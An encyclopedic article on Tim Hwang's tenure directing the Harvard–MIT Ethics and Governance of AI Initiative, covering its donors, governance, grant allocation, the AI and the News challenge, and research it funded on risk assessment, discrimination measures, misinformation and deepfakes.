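# Tim Hwang and the Harvard–MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

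## The initiative, and Hwang's job and views as its director

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a philanthropic fund and research programme that paid for work on the social effects of artificial intelligence between 2017 and 2022. Its donors placed it at two university centres in Cambridge, Massachusetts: Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, known for its work on internet law and policy, and the MIT Media Lab, a technology and design laboratory. These "anchor institutions" used the money for their own projects, and the initiative also made grants to outside universities, campaign groups, newsrooms and small software companies. In all, it awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees.

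Tim Hwang, a lawyer and researcher who had led Google's public policy work on AI, was the initiative's first director. He coordinated with the anchor institutions to choose projects, and he oversaw the grants. Other people conceived and funded the initiative. The donors had announced the fund and a first round of grants months before the committee that hired him existed.

### Why the donors acted

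In 2022 the consultancy Caribou Digital evaluated the initiative for the Miami Foundation, the charity that managed its money. The evaluators, Etulain, Barry and Horváth, connect the initiative's founding with several events of 2016. In May the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American courts were using to score how likely defendants were to reoffend. That summer, news broke of the first death in a car running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Misinformation spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. In September Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to do research and recommend good practice. Martin Tisné of Luminate, one of the donors, recalled "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all".

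This explanation dates from five years later, and the founding announcement of January 2017 (Omidyar Network, 2017) mentions none of these events. But the fund's first plans fit them well. When Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first grants that July, it listed three areas where work would begin, each with an obvious counterpart in the headlines of 2016: media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles.

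Companies that built AI had set up the Partnership on AI to discuss the technology's ethics, and the initiative's leaders wanted money for such work that did not come from those companies. Etulain and colleagues write that the initiative's vision included the idea of a counterweight to industry. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, from the launch, makes the point more mildly. It says that a base in two universities could bring in voices that "industry-driven" efforts might not, and that there was room for everyone, including the Partnership. The initiative was never completely separate from industry. Reid Hoffman, one of its two largest donors, had co-founded LinkedIn and sat on the board of Microsoft, one of the Partnership's five founding companies.

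The founders also chose to focus more on AI's present dangers than on its long-term ones. Urs Gasser, Berkman Klein's executive director, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that his centre was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'", meaning the humanlike machines of science fiction, than on systems already affecting people's lives. The initiative's three areas reflect the same priority.

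### The money, and who controlled it

Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, pledged $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism and the arts, pledged $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta pledged $1 million each, for the total of $27 million announced in January.

Etulain and colleagues give a total of $26 million. They credit the Omidyar share to Luminate, an organisation founded by The Omidyar Group, and do not list Pallotta, whose $1 million equals the difference. The July 2017 release lists him as a donor, but by March 2019 Hwang did not include him among the funders he thanked in the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*, a post about its open competition for journalism projects. Perhaps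 the money never arrived or Pallotta withdrew, but none of these documents explains his omission.

The Miami Foundation was the fiscal sponsor, meaning it held the money and did the administration for a project with no legal body of its own. According to the Knight Foundation, the Miami Foundation had this role because it already managed funds for other organisations, including Knight, and could handle the day-to-day paperwork.

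Who decided on grants is harder to establish. According to the January 2017 announcement, a "governing board" of the main donors and the two anchor institutions would distribute awards. The FAQ lists eight "principals" of the fund. Three came from the donors: Hoffman, Omidyar and Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen. Four came from the anchor institutions: Joi Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi of the Media Lab, and Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain of Berkman Klein. The eighth was Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland.

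Etulain and colleagues describe a different body, a steering committee that began work in October 2017. It had 18 members, six of whom could vote, and its task was to "advise on processes and grantee selection". They do not say who the six were, or whether the committee replaced the governing board or sat beneath it. Because the committee was advisory, someone else made the final decisions, and the published accounts do not make clear who did so while Hwang was director. They do show that half of the fund's named principals worked for the two anchor centres, which went on to receive most of its money. The largest grantees therefore helped to run the fund, an arrangement the donors had announced openly from the start.

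### Hwang's route to the job, and his dates in it

Hwang has a degree from Harvard College and a law degree from Berkeley. Before the initiative, he led Intelligence and Autonomy, a two-year research project at the Data & Society institute in New York. The MacArthur Foundation supported the project, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tim Hwang*. In October 2018, he told SFMOMA, the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, that he and his collaborator Madeleine Elish had studied how people think about autonomous machines. He singled out the idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator has less and less control as automation takes over more of a task, yet still takes the blame when something goes wrong.

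By his account, Hwang worked on public policy at Google from roughly 2014 to 2016. He told VentureBeat that when he joined, the company had no settled positions on questions such as what AI would do to jobs or what fairness should mean in an automated system. He worked with its lawyers, researchers and others to decide what those positions should be. He also explained the technology to policymakers, regulators and civil society groups, partly so that everyone meant the same thing by "AI".

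Hwang came to the initiative with a wide circle of contacts. The Oxford Internet Institute's *IRL Podcast* (2018) lists the Knight Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, among his earlier associations. The Knight Foundation became a donor to the initiative, and Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation became grantees, as did Data & Society. The initiative found most of its outside grantees through the contacts of its director and of the anchor institutions.

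In the VentureBeat interview, Hwang said that as director he was responsible for everything from paperwork to strategy, including getting the fund running, working out where its money should go, and connecting what it funded to the work at Harvard and MIT. He looked for subjects that commercial investors would neglect, to the public's detriment. Etulain and colleagues similarly describe the job as coordinating and overseeing. Neither they nor Hwang say that he could approve a grant alone.

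Hwang's starting date is uncertain. Etulain and colleagues write that the steering committee hired him, and they date the committee to October 2017. That would put his arrival after the first $7.6 million in grants, which the fund announced on 10 July 2017 without mentioning him. In an undated VentureBeat interview, however, he discusses the grants "we have given out so far" and seems familiar with the reasoning behind them. The interview must be from late 2017, because it discusses the minister for AI whom the United Arab Emirates had appointed that October. Hwang may have been involved before the committee formally hired him, or he may have been speaking for his new employer. This evidence doesn't justify crediting him with the July grants.

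The date Hwang left is more certain than the date he started. Poynter (2019), a journalism institute's news site, quoted him as director on 12 March 2019, and UT Austin's *AI Is Tricky* (2019) introduced him as the former director on 24 September 2019, so he left between those dates. Neither page gives a reason. If he did start in October 2017, he held the post for between 17 and 23 months, while the initiative continued until 2022. He went on to a research fellowship at Georgetown University's CSET, which studies technology and national security, and by 2025 he was a senior fellow at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

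### Companies, ministers and experts

As director, Hwang worried most about who was making AI. When he announced the journalism competition in August 2018, he complained that "a handful of private companies" were driving most of the development (Hwang 2018). Two months later, he told SFMOMA that this was because machine learning needs a great deal of data and computing power, which firms like Google and Facebook already had. As a result, an essential technology was taking shape inside "fairly opaque entities".

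Of the possible remedies, Hwang was "most bullish" about changing researchers' norms. He argued that researchers were among the people most troubled by how their employers used AI, and that the companies depended on them. He also thought government had a role, but expected the action to come from cities and states, and pointed to a council on algorithmic transparency that New York had set up. That expectation held up reasonably well among the initiative's own grantees. The public-sector changes they later reported to Etulain and colleagues were all local and in the United States.

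When VentureBeat asked whether other governments should copy the Emirates and appoint a national minister for AI, Hwang replied that he was "skeptical of the notion of having a cabinet-level minister" for a technology with so many uses. He cared more about how to divide responsibility within government, and thought that "by and large" people who knew each field should write its rules, such as career highway safety experts for self-driving cars. He allowed that some countries might create "czar type positions" to speed up the use of AI for economic growth, depending on local politics. He did not object in the same way to that role, which differs from writing safety rules.

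He applied the same reasoning inside companies. AI Now, a New York research institute funded by the initiative, had suggested that AI developers employ people from the professions their products affect, such as doctors at a medical start-up. Hwang was "totally on board" with the idea. He said that an AI system makes sense only in its setting, since similar technology might sort cat photos or aim a weapon. The open question, in his view, was how having a doctor on staff would change a firm's workflow, profits and decisions. AI Now's position on regulation was also close to Hwang's. Its 2018 report called for stronger sector-specific oversight, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *AI Report Recommends Stronger Ethical Safeguards*.

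There are good reasons to regulate AI by sector. A car that brakes too late and a risk score that keeps the wrong person in jail are both software failures, but deciding how much failure to tolerate requires knowledge of roads for the first and of courts for the second. A ministry of AI would have to hire people with that knowledge or do without it. Most machine-learning products in 2017 also did a single job, so it made sense to write rules for each sector.

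The argument is weaker when many sectors share one system. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a police force all rent the same model from the same cloud company. The health regulator can examine how the hospital uses it, and the banking regulator how the bank does, but neither has an obvious mandate to examine how the company trained it. If one regulator finds a flaw, it may go uncorrected in the other sectors. General-purpose models, which can both draft contracts and answer medical questions, have since made such sharing normal.

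Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018) argued that writers on AI's social effects treated computer chips as a mere source of speed, when the design and supply of chips also help determine who controls the technology. He expected specialised chips to let trained models run on small devices. That could protect privacy, because personal data need not leave a phone, but it could also spread surveillance and make faulty models harder to repair. Training, by contrast, would stay in a small number of large data centres. Techniques that replace real-world data with simulation would favour firms that already had a lot of computing power, and other industries might end up renting AI from a few of them. He also expected the semiconductor supply chain to become a point of conflict between the United States and China. He concluded that hardware is easier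 to monitor than software or data, because its production is more centralised, and so gives governments a "tangible point of control" through export controls, industrial policy and technical standards. This advantage might not last, he added, if researchers found ways to train models with less computation. The byline calls him a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, one of the initiative's anchor institutions, but that does not show that the initiative funded the paper, and neither the July 2017 nor the March 2019 list of awards includes it. A Skoll Foundation biography, written while he was director, presents the subject as his own current research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which has 19 authors, several of them from OpenAI, later took up the same theme.

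The paper fits poorly with the interview. Highway engineers and doctors are not the people to handle export controls on chips, or the additional duties that the paper suggests regulators may come to place on model makers before release. The two positions can be partly reconciled if experts in each field write the rules for use, while trade and industry departments deal with the chips, and nobody needs a minister for AI. But that leaves the model itself without a regulator. Hwang may have come to see this. In September 2019, after he had left the initiative, UT Austin reported that he still wanted to concentrate on the fields with the greatest need, such as healthcare and surveillance, but also suggested that fair international benefits from AI might require "a technical space in government". The phrase is the university's paraphrase, and it is too vague to show that he had changed his mind.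 It could describe an expert office that advises every regulator, which would fix much of the weakness in his 2017 argument without creating the minister he had doubted.

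## How grants were chosen and where the money went

Hwang told VentureBeat that he chose grants by asking what would get "systematically underinvested in to public detriment" while AI was "deep in the hype cycle" and attracting plenty of investment.

One of his examples was auditing the software that courts use to score defendants. Hwang suspected that some of these products were not as good as their makers claimed, and he wanted practical tools for checking whether the software treated people fairly. The example fits his test because a vendor has little reason to pay for an audit that might embarrass it, and few defendants could afford to commission one.

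His other example was federated learning, a way of training AI that exposes less personal data. A company sends the model to its users' phones instead of collecting their data on its own servers, as is usual. Each phone adjusts the model using the data stored there and sends back only the adjustments, which the company averages to improve the model. It is harder to call this neglected, because Google researchers had introduced the method in 2016 and the company was testing it in its phone keyboard by the time of the interview.

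The grants followed the first example more closely than the second. Etulain and colleagues list $300,000 for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which studied pretrial risk assessment (software that scores how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again). The Electronic Frontier Foundation received $235,000 for legal briefs on opening up the code of software used in criminal cases. Harvard's engineering school received $135,000 to study whether judges decide differently when they can see the main factors behind a score. None of the evaluation's grant descriptions mentions federated learning. However, the descriptions are brief and may leave out some of the anchor institutions' work on privacy.

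### Three ways to get a grant

The initiative awarded $23,325,884 through three channels. Five annual grants to the anchor institutions came to $14,482,436, or 62% of the total. Berkman Klein received $8,314,773 of this over three years, and the Media Lab $6,167,663 over two. Twenty-nine "network grants", averaging about $280,000 and totalling $8,093,448 (35%), went to outside organisations that the initiative found through its contacts.

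The remaining $750,000 (3%) went to the seven winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge, the only channel with an open call. The Markup, a start-up newsroom that investigates technology, received as much in a single network grant as all seven winners combined.

Etulain and colleagues write that the selection process was supposed to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset". The initiative would make decisions quickly, respond to opportunities as they arose and avoid too much formality. Still, the anchor institutions submitted a joint written proposal, dated April 2017, and sent a covering memo to the fund's principals in June. The director and the anchor institutions found the candidates for the network grants, but it is unclear who gave the final approval.

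There was a reasonable case for working this way. In 2017 the field was small enough for a well-connected director to know many of the people in it. Open calls also waste a lot of applicants' time, and more than 98% of the entries to the news challenge won nothing.

It is less clear that informality made the initiative fast. The donors announced the fund in January 2017 and its first grants six months later. The news challenge, which included two rounds of review and interviews, took seven months from announcement to winners. This comparison slightly understates the speed of the informal method, because the founders also had to set up the fund in those six months. Decision times for the later network grants would be a better test, but the evaluation does not include them.

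### The first round

Of the $7.6 million announced in July 2017, $5.9 million went to the anchor institutions and $1.7 million to seven other organisations. The MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* describes what each of the seven planned to do:

- AI Now would study bias, data collection and healthcare as AI entered critical infrastructure.
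- Data & Society would study the human labour hidden inside supposedly automatic systems.
- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, England, would bring lawyers and engineers together on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand a model's workings. The European Union's new data protection law, due to take effect in 2018, had made this urgent.
- Access Now, a digital rights group, would work from Brussels on practical guidelines for the same law, with case studies in France and Hungary.
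- Digital Asia Hub, in Hong Kong, would hold workshops and write case studies on the forces shaping AI in Asia.
- ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, would study AI in Latin America and host a symposium on AI and inclusion with Berkman Klein. More than 170 people from over 40 countries took part.
- FAT ML, a workshop on fairness in machine learning that later became the FAccT conference, would hold a research conference.

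Four of these seven were based outside the United States. Of the 22 network grants made after the first round, only three clearly went to organisations based abroad: the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Regina in Canada, and GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. Hwang was probably hired between the first round and the later grants, but that doesn't show that he caused the change. The anchor institutions also suggested grantees, and the steering committee was new too.

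### The news challenge

The challenge opened on 12 September 2018. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative invited ideas on four problems:

- making online platforms more open about how they use AI to filter information;
- detecting and countering AI-made propaganda, such as fake video and convincing bots;
- helping journalists understand and explain AI;
- redesigning platforms and news services to serve the public better.

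The initiative mainly wanted to pilot projects "that would otherwise not occur", a criterion close to Hwang's underinvestment test. It expected to give each winner between $75,000 and $200,000 for a year's work.

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *AI and the News* (2018) let anyone in the world enter, as long as they wrote in English. Reviewers would judge each idea on its strength and originality, its likely effect on one of the four problems, whether others could copy it, and whether the applicants could carry it out. Winners would own their work but would usually have to release any software as open source. The grants would not cover universities' overheads.

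The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative received more than 500 applications, half from outside the United States. In December, its *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* listed the remaining entries. The BBC wanted to detect fabricated audio and video, a consultancy proposed a fellowship for journalists in West Africa, and WURD Radio wanted to make sure coverage of AI included African Americans. The finalists then supplied budgets and answered further questions before a second review and interviews. The initiative announced seven winners on 12 March 2019.

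Under the rules, the initiative would choose the winners, and outside advisers and Knight Foundation staff would help read the applications. The rules don't specify which person or committee within the initiative made the final decision. Hwang and Paul Cheung, Knight's director of journalism and technology innovation, write in *Announcing 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018) that the initiative led the competition "in coordination with" the anchor institutions.

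The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative published the names of 48 reviewers. Most came from journalism and universities, but some worked for Google, Microsoft, Apple and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Another reviewer worked for the Seattle Times, which won a grant. That reviewer is not on the December list of first-phase reviewers, so they may have joined for the second phase, when the Seattle Times was already a finalist. The Associated Press, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and the Digital Public Library of America also each had a reviewer and a finalist entry, but none won.

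The list does not show who reviewed which entry. The rules do not require reviewers to recuse themselves from their own employers' applications, though reviewers may well have done so, as is normal in such competitions.

Judging by their descriptions, none of the seven winning projects set out to monitor or redesign the big platforms, although two of the four problems concerned such work. Some finalists did propose it. Michigan State University wanted to show how social media companies' classification of their users affects the news those users see, and the University of Colorado planned a news service whose recommendations editors and readers could inspect and control. Little can be concluded from this, because there were only seven winners and the platforms' employees were a small minority of the reviewers.

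### What the winners produced

Etulain and colleagues give the size of each grant and what the winners reported by early 2022.

| Winner | Grant | Project | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuckRock, a US public records service | $150,000 | Sidekick, machine-learning tools for sorting large sets of government documents | Launched Sidekick |
| Seattle Times | $125,000 | A year of reporting on AI, automation and work | Scores of articles; one, on anti-surveillance measures, went viral |
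| Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism, City University of New York | $100,000 | Training community journalists to investigate AI systems | A fellowship programme, expert videos and primers |
| Legal Robot, a US software company | $100,000 | Collecting government contracts and extracting data from them | A "Legal Data Commons" and a tool for gathering public records |
| Rochester Institute of Technology | $100,000 | Detecting AI-made video and audio | DeFake, a detection tool that journalists helped to test, and published research |
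| Tattle, an Indian technology group | $100,000 | Helping fact-checkers deal with misinformation on WhatsApp | Open-source tools and a searchable archive |
| Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation | $75,000 | Investigating algorithms in Latin America | Eight investigations and a guide for journalists |

Hwang later told the evaluators that challenge grants tended to be "smaller, more experimental" and not necessarily tied to established organisations. That description fits Tattle and Legal Robot better than the city's main newspaper and two university departments that also received grants.

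Tattle has the best evidence that its grant made a lasting difference. Its founders had run it as an open-source project alongside full-time jobs, which they left to work on it. One of them told the evaluators that the grant "made Tattle an organization". By early 2021, more than 30 researchers and journalists had asked for its data and tools. That is a modest number, but they were the kind of people Tattle had built them for.

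MuckRock has much bigger numbers, but they are weak evidence of what the grant achieved. The evaluation presents Sidekick as a case of large-scale uptake and quotes MuckRock's co-founder Michael Morisy, who said that 4,000 newsrooms and 70,000 registered users were on "our platform". One tool that needs no registration had about 300,000 users a month. Morisy was describing everything MuckRock offers, including the public records service it had run for years before the grant, so his figures don't show how many newsrooms, if any, used Sidekick.

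There are no comparable figures for the other two software projects. Etulain and colleagues found little information about how many people used the initiative's products and had trouble telling whether some were still active. The reporting projects are easier to judge because the newsrooms had promised articles and published them. Chequeado also said that technology companies contacted it after its investigations and told it they had not known about the harm their systems caused, but it could not disclose the companies' names.

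### Where the money ended up

Academic institutions made up 46% of the grantees and received 80% of the money. The two anchor institutions alone received 62% of the total. Of the network grants, nearly $1.3 million, or 16%, went to other parts of Harvard. This included $700,000 for the Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, and $60,000 for an accelerator for projects from Assembly, a fellowship programme that the anchor institutions ran together. In all, Harvard received about $9.6 million, or 41% of everything the initiative awarded.

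Two of the nominally independent grantees had also grown out of the anchor institutions. Berkman Klein had incubated Digital Asia Hub, which received $100,000. The Data Nutrition Project, which designs labels describing the contents and flaws of datasets, started in Assembly and received $230,000. This is predictable when funders look for grantees through their own contacts. The projects were not necessarily poor, but an equally good group with no contacts in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had little chance of a network grant.

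Etulain and colleagues count six of the 39 grantees (15%) as based outside the United States, with two each in South America, Britain and Asia. The true figure is probably higher. Their count has no grantees in Canada, where the University of Regina is, or in continental Europe, although the July 2017 announcement placed Access Now in Brussels. It also includes only two of the three British grantees (the Oxford Internet Institute, the Leverhulme Centre and GovAI). Adding the three missing grantees brings the total to nine, or 23%, but together the nine received only about $1.9 million, or 8% of the money.

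The evaluators conclude that the initiative "could have done more" about diversity, given its international ambitions. They recommend that similar funds survey a field before choosing grantees and consider limiting how many grants go to one type of organisation or one country.

A larger open competition would have helped with some of this. Universities received only 27% of the news challenge money, and none of it went to Harvard or MIT. Half of the challenge's applicants came from abroad, but organisations outside the United States won 23% of its money, hardly more than their share of the network grants (about 21%). The initiative spent so much of its money in the United States mostly because it was built around two American universities, a decision made before Hwang was hired.

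### The COGSEC grants

The initiative also gave Hwang himself a grant for COGSEC, a conference on countering online disinformation, held on Zoom on 4 and 5 March 2021. According to the Strauss Center's *The Cognitive Security Conference (COGSEC)* (2021), the conference offered practical workshops on finding and stopping disinformation campaigns, and competitions to expose weak points in the way information spreads. The Strauss Center hosted it with the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin. Etulain and colleagues report 874 attendees, citing a final report that Hwang submitted in October 2021.

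The evaluation's list of grants includes two COGSEC awards at "$400,000 each", one to the university and one to Hwang, the only individual on the list. Those amounts can't be right, because all the awards outside the anchor institutions total $8,843,448 and the other entries on the list add up to $8,383,551, which leaves $459,897 for both COGSEC grants. That remainder may also have to cover a University of Utah project, which appears among the initiative's products but has no grant listed. Perhaps the two COGSEC grants totaled $400,000, or perhaps one was $400,000 and the other no more than about $60,000. The evaluation doesn't include enough information to determine how much Hwang received.

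The date of his award also matters because he left the director's job during 2019. According to the evaluation, the initiative made nine grants in 2017, 15 in 2018 and 14 in 2019, plus one to a grantee with no known dates. If those counts are complete, it probably approved at least one of the COGSEC grants by the end of 2019, more than a year before the conference. That could have been before or after Hwang left.

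Hwang had overseen all the grants, and the evaluation does not record who proposed or approved his award. Neither the evaluation nor the rules of the news challenge mentions a conflict-of-interest policy. None of this shows that he did anything improper. The conference took place and drew a good audience, and the evaluators openly named him as a recipient.

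## What the research on justice, information and autonomy found

The initiative later renamed its three areas of work. Social and criminal justice became "AI and Justice", media and information quality became "Information Quality", and autonomous vehicles became "Autonomy and Interaction". Its website set out the questions for each. Under AI and Justice, the initiative asked which laws and institutions should govern automation throughout public administration, with criminal justice as one example. Under Information Quality, it asked how to measure machine learning's influence on public debate, how platforms and the public might govern it together, and how to base disinformation policy on better evidence. Under Autonomy and Interaction, it asked what moral intuitions people bring to autonomous systems, with self-driving cars now one example, and how engineers might build those intuitions in.

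The new questions seem to draw partly on research already under way at the anchor institutions. One was how "causal modeling" might change the role of automation in criminal justice. A group from the Media Lab and Harvard had proposed such a change in December 2017.

### What risk scores are for

ProPublica's 2016 report on COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants, started an argument about what would make a score fair. Critics wanted the tool to make mistakes at the same rate for black and white defendants. Its defenders cared more about calibration, meaning that a given score should imply the same chance of reoffending whatever the person's race. An imperfect score generally can't meet both demands if the two groups reoffend at different recorded rates.

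Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argued that participants in this debate had skipped the question of what the scores were for. They acknowledge the fund's support, and two of the five authors, Joi Ito and Jonathan Zittrain, were among the fund's eight principals.

Their argument starts with the history of American risk assessment, which in the 1920s consisted of loosely structured interviews. Clinicians used them to look for treatments that might help an offender. Statistical tools replaced the interviews after they fell out of favour in the 1970s. These tools used regression, which finds the facts about people that tend to go with a later outcome and weights them to give the best forecast. They relied mainly on facts that nobody can change, such as age and criminal history. A judge can use the resulting score to decide whom to lock up, but not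 to work out what would make someone less likely to reoffend. The forecast may also be partly self-fulfilling, because going to jail makes people lose jobs and weakens their family ties.

Later tools added problems that a court could try to address, such as drug use and unemployment, but their designers still selected these by regression. Barabas and colleagues object that regression can't separate the causes of crime from things that merely accompany it. In an example they borrow from Prins and Reich, heavy policing of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment therefore predicts rearrest, and a risk assessment might list it as something to treat. But a course that changed people's attitudes would not reduce arrests, because the policing would be just as heavy. Machine learning doesn't solve this, since engineers typically keep or drop a variable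 according to whether it improves the forecast.

The authors wanted courts to use experiments instead. Researchers would assign some people at random to a programme, leave others out, and compare the two groups' outcomes. One such trial in Philadelphia found that light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. Where random assignment is impossible or unethical, researchers can compare similar people who happened to receive different treatment. Machine learning could still suggest possible causes for experiments to test.

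The main reply is that a judge at a bail hearing has to predict anyway whether the defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime. Without a score, the judge has to guess, and some researchers believe software predicts more accurately. Barabas and colleagues answer that even a bail hearing is a chance to intervene, because the judge chooses the conditions of release as well as whether to allow it. They cite evidence that high cash bail, which often keeps people in jail, increases reoffending in the long run.

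They are right that the conditions matter, but this doesn't remove the need for prediction. If a trial shows that supervision works but there are only enough officers to supervise a third of defendants, the court still has to predict which ones would benefit most. In the policing example, a judge can't order fewer patrols, so a correct diagnosis might be more useful to the city council than to the court. They also did not build or test the kind of diagnostic tool they proposed, so their paper gives a good reason to run more experiments but no evidence that courts would do better with such a tool.

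### Measuring discrimination

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) concluded in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that, under European Union law, software probably couldn't check its own decisions for discrimination. They acknowledge support from the Miami Foundation, which held the initiative's money. Wachter and Mittelstadt's employer, the Oxford Internet Institute, was also one of the grantees.

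European courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a difference is too large, and what might justify it. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of the law, but it leaves programmers with no fixed legal threshold to write into their code. A company that picks its own threshold is making a decision that belongs to the courts.

The courts have also been inconsistent about statistics. In some cases they have asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people harmed. This test works well enough for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. In the paper's example, a company with 100 white and 10 black employees adopts a rule that harms all 10 black employees. If the rule also harms 10 white employees, black employees are no longer the majority of those harmed, even though the other 90 white employees are unharmed.

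The authors prefer to compare the group's share of the losers with its share of the winners. If D is the proportion of rejected people who belong to the group, and A is the proportion of accepted people who do, there is a demographic disparity when D is greater than A. Conditional demographic disparity makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having applied to the same university department. One can then average the results, giving more weight to departments with more applicants:

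CDD = (n₁ × DD₁ + n₂ × DD₂ + …) / n

Here DD is D minus A within each department, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants to each, and n is the total.

Take an invented university with two departments, each with 100 applicants:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men rejected | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| English | 5 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 35 | 65 |

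Women are 65% of those rejected and 35% of those admitted, so the overall disparity is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. But in engineering they are 20% of both groups, and in English they are 80% of both, so the disparity in each department is zero, and so is the conditional disparity. Women did worse overall because most of them applied to English, which rejected three-quarters of both its male and female applicants.

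Admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, showed a similar pattern in the 1970s. In the figures Wachter and colleagues use, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones, a disparity of 0.14. After adjusting for department, the shares were 40% and 42%, a disparity of −0.02, slightly in women's favour.

The difficult part is choosing what to condition on. Comparing applicants within departments is reasonable if women chose English freely, but if the university steered them away from engineering, the same comparison would hide the discrimination. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to judges and say the measure can't show whether a disparity is illegal. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) argues that both fairness metrics and European judges' reasoning often rest on unstated moral assumptions.

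Amazon added the measure to SageMaker Clarify, a tool it launched in December 2020 to help its cloud customers check data and models for bias. According to Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability software*, Sanjiv Das, a finance professor working with the Clarify team, found the paper while reviewing the literature. He called the measure his favourite in the product. Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later joined Amazon.

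This is unusually clear evidence that a funded paper changed a commercial product, but the paper's warnings were not passed on as well as its formula. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software* (2021) calls the measure a new "test" for ensuring fairness. The authors had written in the paper that the measure gives no pass or fail, and they credited computer scientists with proposing the underlying idea years earlier. A Clarify customer also has to choose what to condition on without a judge's help. Neither Amazon nor Oxford says how many customers have used the measure. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, but existing customers can keep using it and anyone can calculate the measure with ordinary software.

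### Why people share false news

Information Quality included the question of how to base disinformation policy on evidence. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues ran some of the best-known experiments on this. Pennycook was then at the University of Regina, one of the initiative's grantees, so the initiative probably paid for part of this research.

Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, ran two experiments with more than 1,700 American adults recruited online. In the first, they showed participants true and false headlines about the pandemic, and asked some whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. People were much better at telling true from false when asked about accuracy. They seemed willing to share headlines they could have recognised as false.

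One explanation is that people know a story is false and share it anyway, to annoy others or cause trouble. Another is that they don't think about accuracy when deciding what to share. A reminder about accuracy should help only in the second case. In the second experiment, the researchers asked some participants to rate the accuracy of one headline unrelated to COVID-19 before they began. This nearly tripled the gap between their willingness to share true headlines and false ones.

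The threefold improvement started from a very small gap. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated the second experiment with 701 people and found no significant effect. Following their two-stage plan, they then recruited 882 more. In the combined sample, the gap was 0.10 standard deviations without the reminder and 0.14 with it, an increase of about 40%. They did not correct the significance test (p = .017) for analysing the data twice.

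*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022) combines 20 of the original group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and finds that prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10%. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but it is modest, and it was measured by asking people in surveys what they would share.

The evidence that the prompts work is stronger than the evidence for why they work. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (2024) reports that the wording of a sharing question changes how well people separate true statements from false ones, while the wording of an accuracy question does not. Some of the original gap between believing and sharing may therefore come from how the researchers phrased their questions rather than from inattention. A platform could still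 use the prompts without knowing exactly why they work, but it should expect only a small improvement.

### Hwang on political deepfakes

Hwang's own interest in misinformation included deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. In 2019 he told Inverse that anyone who wanted to smear a candidate with a fake video would probably still use simpler methods for the time being. For example, someone had made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk in a widely shared video just by slowing it down. In 2018 someone had sped up footage of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta to make his arm movements look more aggressive.

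That year IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that a group of AI and policy experts had bet cocktails on whether a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it, by the end of 2018. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* gives the sceptics some support, but it doesn't settle the bet. It is about the American midterms, while the bet covered candidates anywhere, and a video could get two million views without changing a result.

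Hwang later wrote *Deepfakes* (2020), a report on the subject for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The report's biographical note, from May 2020, describes him as the initiative's director, but UT Austin had introduced him as its former director eight months earlier. The note may have been out of date.

Hwang's view was reasonable in 2019, but it depended on simple editing being easier than using AI, which is no longer a safe assumption. By the 2026 US midterms, campaigns were using AI-generated video in advertisements.

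### The Moral Machine

The initiative's most famous research, the Moral Machine, began as a website that Media Lab researchers launched in June 2016, seven months before the donors announced the fund. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) thank the fund in *The Moral Machine experiment* for supporting four of them, so it helped with the later work but wasn't the source of the idea.

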